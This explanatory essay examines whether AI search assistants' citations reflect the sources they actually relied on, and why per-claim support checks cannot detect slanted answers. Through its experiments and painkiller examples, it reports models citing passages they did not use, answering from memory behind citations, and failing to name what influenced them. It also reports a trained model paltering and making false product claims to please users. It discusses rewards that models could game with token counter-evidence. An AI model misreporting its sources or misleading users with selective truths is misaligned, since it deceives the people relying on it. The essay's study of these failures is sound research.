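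The model first answered questions from Natural Questions with citations to five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a phrase of two to four tokens that the model had given a citation for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage. They ran the question again and checked whether the model cited the altered passage for that phrase. The phrase without its context is not evidence, so they took such a citation as a sign that the model was matching words.

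The answer contained the phrase again in 63 to 70 per cent of cases. In those cases, the model cited the altered passage 12 per cent of the time if it was a random passage, 57 per cent if the model had judged it relevant but not cited it before, and 55 per cent if the model had cited it for something else.

The experiment doesn't fully support Wallat and colleagues' summary that up to 57 per cent of citations are unfaithful. The figure is the rate at which one model was misled by a planted phrase, which ordinary passages don't contain. A model might also reasonably read "Emperor penguin" at the end of a passage about the sizes of penguins as an answer to the question. The researchers caution that the test assumes the planted phrase doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

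A later reproduction found a smaller effect. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) planted four words in relevant but uncited passages and measured how often those words accounted for a citation. The rate was 14.0 per cent on Natural Questions, 2.9 per cent on a collection with web pages and longer answers, and 10.7 per cent over four collections. Three search agents trained by reinforcement learning had rates close to their base model's. The lower rates don't refute the original experiment, which used different models and a different measure, but they show that no single percentage applies to all systems.

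A more direct test is to take the source away. In Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, the distinction is between corroborative sources, which support a statement, and contributive ones, which cause the model to write it. To find the contributive ones, their method removes random sets of sentences from the model's input and measures how probable the original response remains. Let *v*ᵢ be 1 if sentence *i* stays and 0 if it goes, and let *f* be the probability of the response. The method then fits this formula:

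log(*f* / (1 − *f*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

The weight *w*ᵢ is the score of sentence *i*. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 random removals were enough, because only two sentences mattered much and the fitting procedure favours solutions in which most weights are zero. Removing sentences at random also helps when two of them contain the same fact. Removing either one alone might change nothing, but about a quarter of the random removals leave out both.

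If the model answered from memory, no sentence should get a high score. A sentence that the model misread should get a high score even though it doesn't support the claim, so the scores can't replace a check of support. The method requires the probabilities that the model assigns to its words, which chatbot users don't have. Developers can also use removal in training, as *SelfCite* (2025) does for its reward.

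*Cited but Unused* (2026) left the passages in place but replaced the answer, wherever it appeared, with a different value. If a model still gave the original value, it must have answered from memory. For the four models with 3 billion parameters or more, 8 to 20 per cent of traceable claims came from memory, and 89 to 100 per cent of those carried a citation. Claims from the passages were cited at about the same rate, so the presence of a citation did not indicate where a claim came from.

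van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the reason inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. They ran each question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, copied internal values from one run into the other, and watched whether the model became more or less likely to start a citation. The decision depended heavily on whether the name in the question, such as "Uganda", also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. This suggests that answering and citing are partly separate processes, at least in one small model and on simple factual questions.

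Asking the model what it relied on can't replace these tests. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer, and told them to end by naming any information they had relied on. The researchers then asked each question four more times without the suggestion, and counted the suggestion as influential if the model had adopted it but gave that answer at most once in the four repeats. Nine of the models named influential suggestions in only 1 to 31 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 named them in 55 per cent, but also named the suggestion in 23 per cent of the cases where it would have given the same answer anyway. Models may treat a user's suggestion differently from a web page, so these rates may not apply to ordinary citations. Training can help. It raised the accuracy of four open models to between 85 and 90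 per cent, where guessing gives 50.

### When an unfaithful citation matters

An unfaithful citation does not harm a reader who checks the whole claim against a source they trust, because the reader is then relying on the source rather than the model.

It matters more if the reader treats the model's agreement as extra evidence. Zhou and colleagues point out that agreement adds some independent confirmation only if the model would have given the same answer without the user's suggestion. The reader can't tell from the answer whether it would have.

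Whether a model used the source it cites also matters when the source changes. Suppose a company's assistant is meant to answer questions about parental leave from an internal policy, which happens to match the law the model learned in training. After the company changes the policy, the assistant may keep giving the old number of weeks while linking to the new document. *Cited but Unused* created the same situation by changing the facts in the passages. Checking whether the source supports the answer would catch the error after the change, but the citation would pass every time before then.

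Some sources are too long or technical for the reader to check. A patient who can't follow a paper on drug interactions may trust the answer because it seems to come from the paper. If the answer came from the model's training and the paper was added afterward because its wording matched, that trust has no basis, even if the answer is right. Developers also need to know where an answer came from, because an error in reading a source needs a different fix from an error learned in training.

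## Why sentence-level checks cannot see a slanted answer

An answer can leave its reader with a false belief, because of what it omits or how it arranges the rest, even if it passes every test described so far: its sources exist, its quotations are exact, each passage supports its claim, each claim is true, and the model drew on the pages it cites. A better support judge wouldn't detect this slant, because citation recall and precision depend only on pairs of claim and cited passage, and the slant isn't in any of those pairs.

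### Ten trials and 1,023 perfect answers

Both citation scores are averages of verdicts on whether citations support the answer's claims. Reordering the sentences changes neither score because the averages include the same verdicts. A relevant source that the system never opened has no verdict, so the scores are the same whether the system missed no relevant studies or a hundred. If an answer of *n* claims scores 100 per cent on both measures, deleting one claim and its citations changes recall from *n*/*n* to (*n* − 1)/(*n* − 1), and both scores stay at 100 per cent.

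The argument assumes that a sentence keeps its meaning when it moves. If "It also lowered blood pressure" ends up after a sentence about a different drug, "it" refers to the wrong drug and a judge should reject the claim. Deleting a supported claim also leaves recall unchanged only if every claim in the answer has support. If 8 of 10 claims have support, deleting one of those 8 lowers recall from 80 to 78 per cent.

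Suppose ten equally good trials have tested a hypothetical painkiller. Three found that it reduced pain more than a placebo did, and seven found no benefit. An answer that describes only the three favourable trials, in one sentence each with a correct link after it, scores 3/3 on both recall and precision. An answer that describes all ten trials this way scores 10/10 on both measures, and one that describes only the other seven scores 7/7.

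A writer can pick one or more of the ten trials, describe them accurately and get a perfect score. There are 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 ways to do this. Seven mention only trials with a benefit, 127 mention only trials without one, and 889 include some of each. DeepTRACE's thoroughness score can't distinguish between these answers either, because it counts only the sources that an answer lists.

Small trials often miss a real benefit, and pooling their results might reveal one, so a fair summary of the ten trials need not simply count how many found a benefit. But a reader who knows of only three trials has no reason to ask about the other seven.

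### A test with the events in the wrong order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested what happens when a text keeps its facts but changes their order. They started with 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a fluent new story that followed the shuffled order. In their example, a man's violence leads a woman to leave him, and she later goes out with someone else. In the shuffled version, she goes out with someone else first, and this seems to provoke the violence.

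The researchers then measured how well automatic checkers separated the accurate summaries from the misleading ones, on a scale where 50 means guessing and 100 means perfect separation. FactScore, which splits a text into small facts and checks each one alone, scored 50.5. Its score stayed between 49.6 and 51.1 however much the program had shuffled the events, as expected if event order doesn't affect it. GPT-4o-mini, the model FactScore ran on, scored 64.2 when it compared the whole story with the source, with a higher score on heavily shuffled stories (68.8) than on lightly shuffled ones (58.6).

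The shuffled stories do seem to contain a falsehood about the order of events, but it lies in the link between two sentences, and splitting the text into separate facts discards that link. The weak result for reading the whole text is less certain, because the models tested were small or are now old.

### Six ways to slant a supported answer

The table shows six ways to slant an answer about the invented painkiller. The last column is for a strict judge who follows Rashkin and colleagues' rule that a claim fails if it leaves out important context.

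| How slant enters | Example | Would a strict support check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of sources | The answer describes the three favourable trials and none of the others | No |
| Choice of facts within a source | A trial found less pain but more nausea, and the answer mentions only the pain | Sometimes, if the judge reads the whole page |
| Dropped qualification | "Less pain in patients under 50" becomes "less pain" | Usually |
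| Emphasis and order | Each favourable trial gets a paragraph, and the other seven share the last sentence | No |
| Accepted premise | Asked why the drug works so well, the answer explains how it blocks pain signals | Only if the answer repeats the premise as a claim |
| Implied conclusion | "Three trials found less pain. Many doctors now prescribe the drug." | No, because no sentence claims that the drug works |

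A strict check can catch slant when the words an answer leaves out are in the text that the judge reads. For example, when a user asked GopherCite whether microwave ovens destroy a gigantic amount of nutrients, it answered no and added that microwaving "might actually promote nutrient retention". The page it quoted limits this to "some cases". According to Menick and colleagues, raters marked the answer as supported, although the quotation they saw included those two words. A stricter rater could have rejected the answer, but no rater could have noticed a second article that GopherCite didn't quote.

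One-sided sources can also come from an ordinary search. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, describe how an early document in favour of a claim can lead a research agent to write similar queries, open more documents of the same kind and stop before it finds any counterevidence. They gave a public research agent the same documents in two orders, with either the supporting or the opposing ones first, and scored each document from −1 to 1 according to which side it favoured. After the agent had chosen two documents, the average score of its reading differed by 0.58 between the two orders. Both runs in each pair began with the same query, but by the fourth search their queries differed in 64 per cent of pairs.

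Search engines don't normally sort results by verdict, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical search. The scores also measure what the agent read, and its report might have been more or less balanced. The size of the effect is unclear for questions from medical reviews, because the paper reports a gap of 0.24 in one place and about 0.04 in another for what appears to be the same quantity.

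Even an unbiased search can produce a slanted answer by chance. If an agent opens three of the ten painkiller trials at random, there is an 18 per cent chance that at least two of them will be favourable.

The evidence that models accept a question's premises is weaker. Nakano and colleagues write that WebGPT usually accepts the assumptions in a question. In a small experiment, they asked it about 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions, each in a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming way. "When did the moon landing happen?" was neutral, and "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" was affirming. The affirming questions seemed to get inaccurate answers more often. However, WebGPT rejected the false beliefs more often than it endorsed them, and the researchers found no clear sign that the wording of the question affected this. Neither result is firm, because the experiment had only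 60 questions.

WebGPT also added its own assumptions to answers. Nakano and colleagues collected 64 answers to "What does a wedding look like?" from one version of the model. Twenty contained the word "America" or "American", while four focused on another named culture. The cited page may strongly support a sentence about a white dress and a father walking his daughter down the aisle, but the answer is still slanted if it uses that sentence to describe weddings in general.

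### Misleading people with true statements

Paltering is psychologists' term for deliberately using true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes it from lying, because every statement is true, and from omission, because the speaker actively encourages the mistake. The paper's opening example is a January 1998 interview in which President Clinton said there "is" no sexual relationship between him and Monica Lewinsky. This was accurate because the relationship had ended months before.

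In two of their experiments, pairs of people negotiated the sale of a property. The buyer knew that a zoning change would soon allow valuable commercial development, but the seller did not. The researchers had each seller ask about the buyer's plans. They told some buyers to answer honestly and others to palter, which meant giving a true but misleading reply, such as that they had only ever done residential development. In the first experiment, with 98 pairs, 83 per cent of the sellers whose buyers were told to palter wrongly believed that the buyer planned to build homes, compared with 38 per cent of those whose buyers were told to be honest. In the second, with 156 pairs, the figures were 84 and 46 per cent. Many buyers in both groups ignored their instructions, so the real effect of a misleading reply may be larger. In the second experiment, the buyers told to palter also made 24 per cent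 more profit than those told to be honest.

Two other experiments tested whether people would rather palter than lie. Participants imagined selling a used car that had twice failed to start in the past year, and a buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. When they could either tell the truth or lie, 56 per cent lied. When they could either tell the truth or give an accurate but evasive reply, 73 per cent evaded the question by saying that the car drove smoothly and had started in the cold last week. In the second experiment the lie paid better than the evasion, yet fewer people lied (48 per cent) than paltered (61 per cent). No participant could choose among all three replies, so the experiments don't show how many liars would have switched to paltering.

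Francesca Gino co-wrote *Artful Paltering* (2017), and the research blog Data Colada has published evidence of fraud in four other papers she co-wrote, so it matters who collected the data for this one. On Many Co-Authors' web page about that question, *Living #49*, three of her four co-authors state that she was involved in collecting data for only one of the eight studies in the journal version, a pilot. The fourth says he doesn't know. This is reassuring about the negotiation and used-car experiments, though it rests on the co-authors' own account.

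A support check would pass the evasive replies about the property and the car if the speaker attached a document for each. The buyer's company really had built only homes, and a mechanic's log could confirm that the car started in the cold. The false belief is the listener's inference, so it never appears in the list of claims. Rashkin and colleagues restate a sentence so that it makes sense alone, but this doesn't add the inference either, because the restatement fills in who and what the sentence is about, not what it suggests.

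Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, apply the idea to language models. One of their examples is a model's statement that a fund "has demonstrated strong returns", which omits the fund's high risks. They report that training on human feedback made paltering more frequent and more harmful. That finding depends on another model's labels for types of speech that people themselves hardly agree on (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.03 and 0.18). The labels did, however, match the majority view in 70 to 90 per cent of cases.

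In their clearest result, a small model trained to satisfy shoppers claimed that a product had the feature they wanted in 68 per cent of the cases where the product data showed otherwise, up from 12 per cent before training. Checking its claims against that data would expose these false statements, but the statement about the fund would pass.

A slanted answer, unlike paltering, does not require an intention to mislead. Rogers and colleagues think people prefer paltering to lying partly because it lets them see themselves as honest. Language models may have no such motive, but a developer who penalizes false statements and ignores misleading ones creates a similar incentive for a model to mislead with true statements.

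### How training can favour one-sided evidence

Nakano and colleagues recognized that WebGPT's training could favour convincing references over representative ones. They saw an early sign of this problem in how WebGPT accepted the assumptions in questions, but their 60-question test doesn't support so strong a reading. They expect the problem to get worse with more capable models and with harder or more subjective questions.

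Menick and colleagues describe the same weakness in GopherCite. A quotation from a study can seem convincing to someone who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate it. They treat contentious claims as a special case, where the system presents one view as the truth although society has no consensus. Hiring more raters per answer may not help, since Menick and colleagues warn that common ways of improving rating quality can worsen this problem by reducing a range of opinions to the majority's.

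A system can acquire this slant through selection alone, without the model ever learning to be one-sided. Suppose a system uses best-of-64 sampling for a question about the painkiller, and each of the 64 attempts opens three of the ten trials at random. A single attempt finds exactly the three favourable ones with a probability of 1 in 120, or less than 1 per cent. The probability that at least one of the 64 does so is:

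1 − (119/120)⁶⁴ ≈ 41%

If the reward model scores a plain "it works" backed by three trials higher than any mixed answer, the user gets the most one-sided answer possible 41 per cent of the time. Whether raters prefer plain answers to mixed ones depends on the question and on their instructions, but they can't mark the plain answer down for ignoring seven trials they haven't been shown.

### What a support check still prevents

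Defenders of support checks can reply that the checks were never meant to detect slant. Rashkin and colleagues defined support without reference to whether a source is right or representative, and Menick and colleagues call quotation one tool to use alongside others. This is a good reply, and support checks limit slant more than readers might infer from the 1,023 perfect answers.

With a strict check in place, a system can't invent an eleventh trial, claim that most trials found a benefit, or state that the drug relieves pain. It can only report what particular trials found and leave the reader to generalize. A sceptical reader can open those trials, see how large they were and look for others like them, which is impossible with a fabricated study. If all ten trials had found nothing, the system would have no favourable trial to cite.

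That last protection weakens as the literature grows. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, about one trial in forty will favour a useless drug by chance. After 200 trials, a system could cite around five real trials that favour the drug. The topics people most want summarised tend to have large literatures.

### When support is the only reward

If a developer rewarded only support, all 1,023 answers about the painkiller would earn the same reward. Training would then not favor the balanced answers, and which answer the model gave would depend on other influences, such as the order of the search results, the wording of the question and tendencies it acquired earlier in training. The model might not become slanted, but the reward would do nothing to correct it if it did.

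Some scoring rules favour the slanted answer. The most useful sentence in a balanced answer is one like "Three of these ten trials found a benefit, and seven did not." No single trial report supports that sentence, so the answer has to cite all ten. Suppose the answer also describes each trial in its own sentence with one citation, for a total of 20 citations. A judge who reads the cited reports together, as Liu and colleagues' raters did, will accept the summary and give the answer full marks. A judge who compares the claim with one source at a time, as in Onweller and colleagues' audit, will reject all ten citations for the summary, and the answer will score 10/20, or 50 per cent. The answer that describes only the three favourable trials scores 100 per cent under either rule. A model trained with the second kind of judge would learn to leave out the summary of how the evidence divides.

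GopherCite's limit of one quotation per answer creates a similar problem, because a single quotation could support a statement about all ten trials only if it came from a review article that already gave the count.

Developers don't normally reward support alone. WebGPT and GopherCite also learned from raters' preferences. But the raters based those preferences on the same extracts the system had selected, so their preferences add no information about the evidence it left out.

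## Measuring and reducing slant in cited answers

A support score adds up verdicts on individual claims, but scoring slant requires judging the whole answer against some standard of fairness. The simplest standard is that the answer should include both sides of a debate.

### One statement for and one against

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues applied this standard to DeepTRACE's 168 debate questions. Each question takes a side, for example "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A language model labels each statement in the answer as agreeing with the question's side, disagreeing with it or neutral. The answer counts as one-sided unless at least one statement agrees and at least one disagrees. A one-sided answer also counts as overconfident if a language model rates its tone 5 out of 5 for confidence.

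The last column of the table shows each system's average number of statements multiplied by the share relevant to the question. Those averages cover all 303 questions in the test, so they are only a rough guide to the debate answers.

| System | One-sided (%) | Overconfident (%) | Relevant statements per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7 | 15.2 | 124 |
| You.com deep research | 63.1 | 19.6 | 24 |
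| Perplexity deep research | 63.1 | 5.6 | 7 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 69.7 | 16.4 | 14 |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1 | 11.2 | 3 |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8 | 0.0 | 5 |

GPT-5's deep research mode had the smallest share of unsupported statements in the audit, 12.5 per cent, but more than half of its answers were one-sided. Answers with a cautious tone can also be one-sided. Nearly all of Copilot's answers were one-sided, though none of those got the top score for confidence.

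Deep research was less one-sided than ordinary search at Perplexity (63 per cent, compared with over 83) and OpenAI (55 per cent for GPT-5, compared with 70). It was more one-sided at Microsoft, where Copilot Think Deeper reached 94.8 per cent and ordinary search had a lower rate than Perplexity's. The researchers class any rate of 40 per cent or more as problematic, which includes every system in the table. The margin of error is up to about eight points either way, and the order of the first few rows could be due to chance. Four of the six percentages are impossible with exactly 168 answers, so some answers were probably missing.

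The rates mostly fall as the number of relevant statements rises, but chance alone would produce this pattern. If one relevant statement in five took the other side at random, an answer with three relevant statements would be one-sided 52 per cent of the time, and an answer with 24 would be one-sided less than 1 per cent of the time.

This makes GPT-5's result more surprising. If one in twenty of its 124 relevant statements took the other side, only 0.2 per cent of its reports should have been one-sided. Either about half of the reports contained nothing for the other side, or the judge sorted concessions into the neutral group. The researchers compared the judge's ratings of confidence and support with people's ratings, but they report no such comparison for sorting statements into sides.

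In one of their examples, the result depends on this sorting. Asked "why should we not ban bottled water?", GPT-5 deep research wrote a long case against a ban. Its examples included a university where 8.5 per cent more plastic bottles entered the waste stream after a ban, because students bought other drinks. But it also gave the environmental reason for a ban and conceded that bottled water has a modest environmental impact. The report passes if the judge counts that concession as a statement for the ban, but fails if the judge calls it neutral.

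The paper presents this report as one-sided, and most readers would probably agree. But the system may not have done anything wrong, since someone who asks why we should not ban bottled water may want only the arguments against a ban. The researchers took their standard from an earlier usability study, whose participants complained that answers to opinionated questions lacked other viewpoints.

### Passing with one extra trial

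The rule checks whether an opposing statement is present, but not how much evidence supports it. The table shows the rule applied to the ten painkiller trials, three of which found a benefit.

| Trials that the answer describes | Share that found a benefit | One-sided? |
|---|---|---|
| The three favourable ones | 100% | Yes |
| The three favourable ones and one other | 75% | No |
| All ten | 30% | No |
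| The seven unfavourable ones | 0% | Yes |

Adding a single null result turns a failing answer into a passing one, with the same score as the complete answer. Of the 1,023 possible selections of trials, 889 pass, including 49 that describe more favourable trials than unfavourable ones, even though seven of the ten trials are unfavourable. If a developer used this rule as a reward, the model could satisfy it by adding a perfunctory sentence to each answer.

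The rule can fail a correct answer when the question is settled. If someone asks why the government faked the moon landing, and every sentence of the reply explains that the landing was real, no statement agrees with the question, so the rule counts the reply as one-sided. The reply would pass if it added that some of the photographs do look staged. Few of ProCon's questions are settled like this, but many policy debates depend on factual questions that are. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether answers were right.

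A graded score would work better. It could compare the share of favourable trials in the answer with the share in the evidence. The four-trial answer would then be 45 points off, and the complete one would be zero points off. But somebody would first have to find all ten trials to calculate the score.

### Asking the question both ways

In a framing test, the researcher asks one question from opposite sides and compares the answers. If the system's account of the facts changes with the wording, at least one of the answers must be misleading, and the researcher doesn't have to decide which. Passing the test proves less, because a slanted system can still give consistent answers, for example by describing only the three favourable trials however the user asks.

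The 60-question experiment with WebGPT was an early test of this kind. WebGPT's developers labelled an answer inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its central or specific claims, and separately recorded whether it affirmed or refuted the false belief behind the question. Questions that affirmed the belief seemed to produce more inaccurate answers, but not more answers that endorsed it. Both can be true because an answer can reject a conspiracy theory and still contain many claims that are hard to verify.

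The second label was also coarse. An answer that began by affirming the belief and later added "but this is a myth" counted as a refutation, no matter how much text came before the reversal. By this label, refutations outnumbered endorsements by a wider margin in larger models.

Newer tests reverse the question so that the same reply means the opposite. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs "Should men and women have the same rights?" with "Should men have more rights than women?" A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself, probably because it tends to agree with whoever is asking. Two "no" answers are harder to interpret, since someone who thinks women should have more rights could consistently give them. The study also tests whether models change their stance when given an argument from each side before a question such as who should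 own Crimea.

*Framing the Narrative* (2026) measured how far wording shifts a model's stance, averaged over nine models and a range of topics and countries. Compared with a survey baseline, wording that favoured one designated side moved the models' stance 0.74 points towards that side, while wording that favoured the other side moved it only 0.23 points the other way. Comparing only the two wordings would have shown a gap of 0.97 points, but not that most of it came from one direction. The study's design can't show whether this difference reflects the models' own political positions or has some other cause.

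A political stance is much simpler than a cited report, which can also change because the system searched for different pages. GPT-5 deep research also answered the opposite question, "why should we ban bottled water?", with a report that mostly argued for a ban. These two reports on one subject illustrate the effect but don't show how often it happens.

### The mix and order of sources

Researchers can also measure slant in the sources that a system cites or reads, without judging the answer at all.

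Stanford University's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 political claims already rated by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization. The models with web search cited PolitiFact most often, followed by outlets such as the Associated Press and CNN. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, classed nearly 99 per cent of the sources as generally credible. The sources leaned left overall, even when the researchers excluded PolitiFact. The researchers don't know whether this is due to the models, the search systems or the content available on the web.

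This is good evidence that credible sources can be politically lopsided as a group, but much weaker evidence that the answers were. An outlet's political lean is an average over everything it publishes, and a CNN article about last month's unemployment rate may contain only the official figures. We would also need to know what mix of sources to expect. If the outlets with high credibility ratings lean left overall, a system that chose among them at random would show the same lean. Removing that lean would mean citing less credible sites or preferring some credible outlets because of their politics.

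Xiao and colleagues scored the documents themselves. In their main test, two open-weight models searched for studies on 200 questions from medical systematic reviews. Each question had about 16 studies available, and the models searched in four rounds. Reversing the order of the same studies moved the average direction of the evidence the models read by 0.24 on a scale from −1 to 1. If every study scored either −1 or 1, this would be equivalent to about one study in eight switching from one score to the other.

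The size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up. The smaller figure of about 0.04 mentioned earlier comes from a separate set of 200 review questions, though the change of questions alone hardly explains a sixfold difference. On 36 contested topics outside medicine, with up to five rounds of searching, the shift was 1.07, more than half the scale. Order plausibly matters more when the documents take opposite sides, since many medical studies find no significant difference and score near zero.

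### Searching for counter-evidence

Order matters partly because early finds steer later searches, so an obvious remedy is to make the system search in more than one direction. Xiao and colleagues cite *Explore Before Committing* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) to show how early directions reinforce themselves. In that study, about 78 per cent of research agents' failures on the BrowseComp benchmark began with a poor choice of direction early in the search, compared with about 6 per cent on GAIA, another benchmark. Agents on BrowseComp that pursued specific candidates but seldom switched between them succeeded only 25 per cent of the time.

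BrowseComp's questions have one correct answer that is hard to find. An agent that commits to an answer too early ends up with the wrong person or event, which is a different failure from a one-sided view of a disputed question. The same mechanism could well cause both, but the study didn't measure slant.

The remedy it proposes, HypoSearch, has four steps:

1. A model decides whether several directions are plausible, and if so writes up to five hypotheses.
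2. A separate search starts from each hypothesis, with a limited budget and without access to the others' findings.
3. Each search returns its evidence for and against the hypothesis and lists what it could not settle.
4. Another agent compares these summaries, then either answers or starts a new round.

On a small version of BrowseComp, HypoSearch raised the accuracy of the model Qwen3.5-122B from 46.7 to 60.0 per cent. But running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer reached 58.3 per cent. All the scores on this test are multiples of one sixtieth, so HypoSearch probably beat that simpler method by a single question. On ResearchRubrics, which grades long reports, it scored between 0.9 and 4.9 points higher than a single search. With another model, Kimi-K25, it used about 139 tool calls per question on the small test, compared with 42 for a single search.

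Suppose a system uses this method on the painkiller. It runs one search for trials that found a benefit and another for trials that found none, then opens and describes three from each. This passes DeepTRACE's rule and is better than describing only the favourable trials, but it makes the evidence look evenly split when it is three to seven. If 97 of 100 trials had found a benefit, the two searches would again return three of each. Searching for counter-evidence shows that it exists, but the system still has to find out what share of the trials it makes up.

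### An opponent and a judge

Debate, in which a second model argues against the answer, is well suited to catching slant by omission. If the answer left out seven trials, for example, the second model can cite them, and the judge only has to confirm that they exist instead of searching for them.

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence that this kind of help works. Doctoral students checked claims from deep research reports in fields where the students had published. On hidden test claims with known answers, they were right 60.8 per cent of the time. They then read the verdicts and reasons of three increasingly strong research agents, one per round, and could revise their own. After the third round, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time.

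The researchers also tracked how individual verdicts changed. When the student was wrong and the agent right, the student switched to the right verdict in 80 per cent of cases. When the student was right and the agent wrong, the agent misled the student in 17 per cent of cases. When both were wrong, the student never found the right verdict. An opponent seems to help by bringing evidence that the judge didn't have.

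This setup is very different from a debate about slant. The agents weren't trying to win, and agents that were might mislead people more often. The students also judged one claim at a time, so they never had to decide whether a whole report was fair. An opponent can cherry-pick too. If each side may present three trials, a judge can't tell whether three out of ten trials support a claim or 97 out of 100 do, unless the rules let the debaters argue about the totals.

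### What the wider literature adds

Xiao and colleagues cite *DeepFact* for a different point, that reports with supported citations can conflict with the broader scientific evidence. Huang and colleagues do argue this in that paper, writing that checking citations conflates support from one text with support from scientific consensus, because the cited source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked. But they don't count how often that happens.

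Their nearest figure is 27.0 per cent, the share of tested claims that lacked support in the literature, excluding claims the researchers had falsified themselves. Many of these errors have nothing to do with one-sided sources. One report gave a correlation of 0.798 between positive emotions and engagement, but the study had not separated positive emotions from negative ones. An ordinary citation check could catch that. The researchers also chose claims that looked important or risky, so the rate for whole reports may be lower.

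The automatic checker DeepFact-Eval searches for evidence beyond the cited pages. It counts a claim as supported only if some source backs it and no equally credible source contradicts any part of it. In the painkiller example, it would reject "the drug relieves pain" but accept three sentences about the three favourable trials, because no other trial contradicts what those three found. A checker that judges claims one at a time can't detect this kind of slant, however widely it searches.

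The wider search is also expensive. With GPT-4.1, the checker was about 83 per cent accurate and cost $1.16 per claim, or about $165 for a report with 142 claims. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost of the report to about $30 but lowered accuracy to 76 per cent. These accuracies may be somewhat too high, because the labels used to score the checker were partly revised using its own verdicts.

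### Comparison with a systematic review

In a systematic review, researchers search for every study on a question using a procedure set in advance, then combine the results. Unlike DeepTRACE's rule, the review provides a list of the relevant trials and a conclusion based on all of them. An auditor can count how many of the listed trials an answer mentions and check whether the answer's overall message agrees with the review's conclusion.

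Xiao and colleagues did a version of this with medical questions. They compared the studies each model read with the full set for the question, and the average direction differed by 0.17 on their scale from −1 to 1. Their full set gives every study equal weight, although a trial with 2,000 patients is usually better evidence than one with 20. They describe the full set as a standard for auditing searches of it, not as the truth about the medical question.

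Reviews go out of date, and they can't include unpublished trials, which are often the ones that found no effect. They are also much rarer outside medicine. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no review, but where one exists, the system may do best to find and cite it.

The Stanford page reports a related experiment, in which the researchers gave models summaries of PolitiFact's own articles and asked them to predict its ratings. In the best set-up, the score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Reasoning had added only 0.06 on average. The test was easy in one respect, because the summaries described the same fact-checks whose ratings the models had to predict. Still, the result shows how closely models follow the evidence they receive. That is a reason to give them good evidence and to worry about who selects it, since a slanted selection would presumably have just as much influence.

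### Checking the summary against everything retrieved

A remedy that takes less work is to compare the sentence that sums up the answer with every page the system opened, including those it didn't cite. Suppose it opened three favourable trials and two unfavourable ones, cited only the three, and concluded that the drug works. An ordinary support check might accept that conclusion, but a judge given the two uncited trials as well could reject it.

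This takes only 18 verdicts for a report with 18 sources, compared with about 2,600 for DeepTRACE's full grid. DeepTRACE's judge could produce these verdicts, but it would also have to record when a source contradicts a claim, because it currently gives contradicting and irrelevant sources the same label.

The method can't reveal a trial the system never opened, so it would miss slant that arises early in the search. It also requires a record of the pages the system opened, which outsiders rarely have. Finally, it needs a summary sentence to check, and some slanted answers contain only a series of favourable results from which the reader draws the conclusion. A person or a model could write down what a typical reader would conclude and check that sentence instead. None of the studies above tested this, so it is unclear how reliably anyone can write such a sentence.

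### Who decides what balance is

Every measure in this section depends on someone's idea of a fair answer. DeepTRACE requires an answer to include both sides. Xiao and colleagues' test counts each study equally. The Stanford finding depends on where someone placed each news outlet on a political scale.

Definitions of balance can conflict. If three of ten painkiller trials are favourable, an answer that describes those three and three unfavourable ones is balanced by DeepTRACE's rule. But if every trial counts equally, the answer overstates the share of favourable trials by 20 percentage points, giving 50 per cent instead of 30. Even the full count could mislead if the three favourable trials were far larger than the other seven.

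False balance is a form of slant in which an answer presents two positions as comparably well supported when the evidence strongly favours one. This can happen even when every quotation is accurate and every claim is supported. Remedies that require answers to present each side are the most likely to cause it, because they apply regardless of the evidence. For example, a developer who tries to make answers about whether the moon landing happened less one-sided will make them worse.

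For factual questions, the best standard is to reflect the weight of the evidence. This standard isn't enough when a question is partly about values. Studies can establish how much plastic waste a ban on bottled water prevents, but not how much waste would justify the ban. Counting documents can't determine how much space each side should get, and the number of web pages in favour of a ban mostly reflects who writes web pages.

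In practice the developer decides what counts as slant by choosing the judge, the threshold and the sources. Users can at least examine that decision if the answer gives its basis. A reader can dispute the claim "A search of two trial registers found ten trials, and three of them reported a benefit" by repeating the search or by pointing out that the three were the largest. A reader can't check "The evidence is mixed", which a system could write whether three trials out of ten or 97 out of 100 reported a benefit.

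## What readers do with citations

A citation protects a reader from an unsupported claim only if somebody follows it. The raters who judged WebGPT and GopherCite had to compare answers with the cited evidence as part of their job, but ordinary users don't. Some of the best records of what users do come from Google. Since 2024, it has put AI Overviews, which are short AI-written summaries with links, at the top of many results pages.

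### Clicks on sources

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, published in July 2025, analysed browsing in March 2025 by 900 US adults who had installed a tracking app. They made 68,879 different Google searches, 18 per cent of which produced a page with an AI summary. Users clicked on a source in the summary in 1 per cent of visits to these pages, and on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent. On pages without a summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits.

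Suppose 1,000 people read a summary with three sources, one of which doesn't support the claim it's cited for. If 1 per cent of readers open a source, that's about ten people, and perhaps three of them open the bad one.

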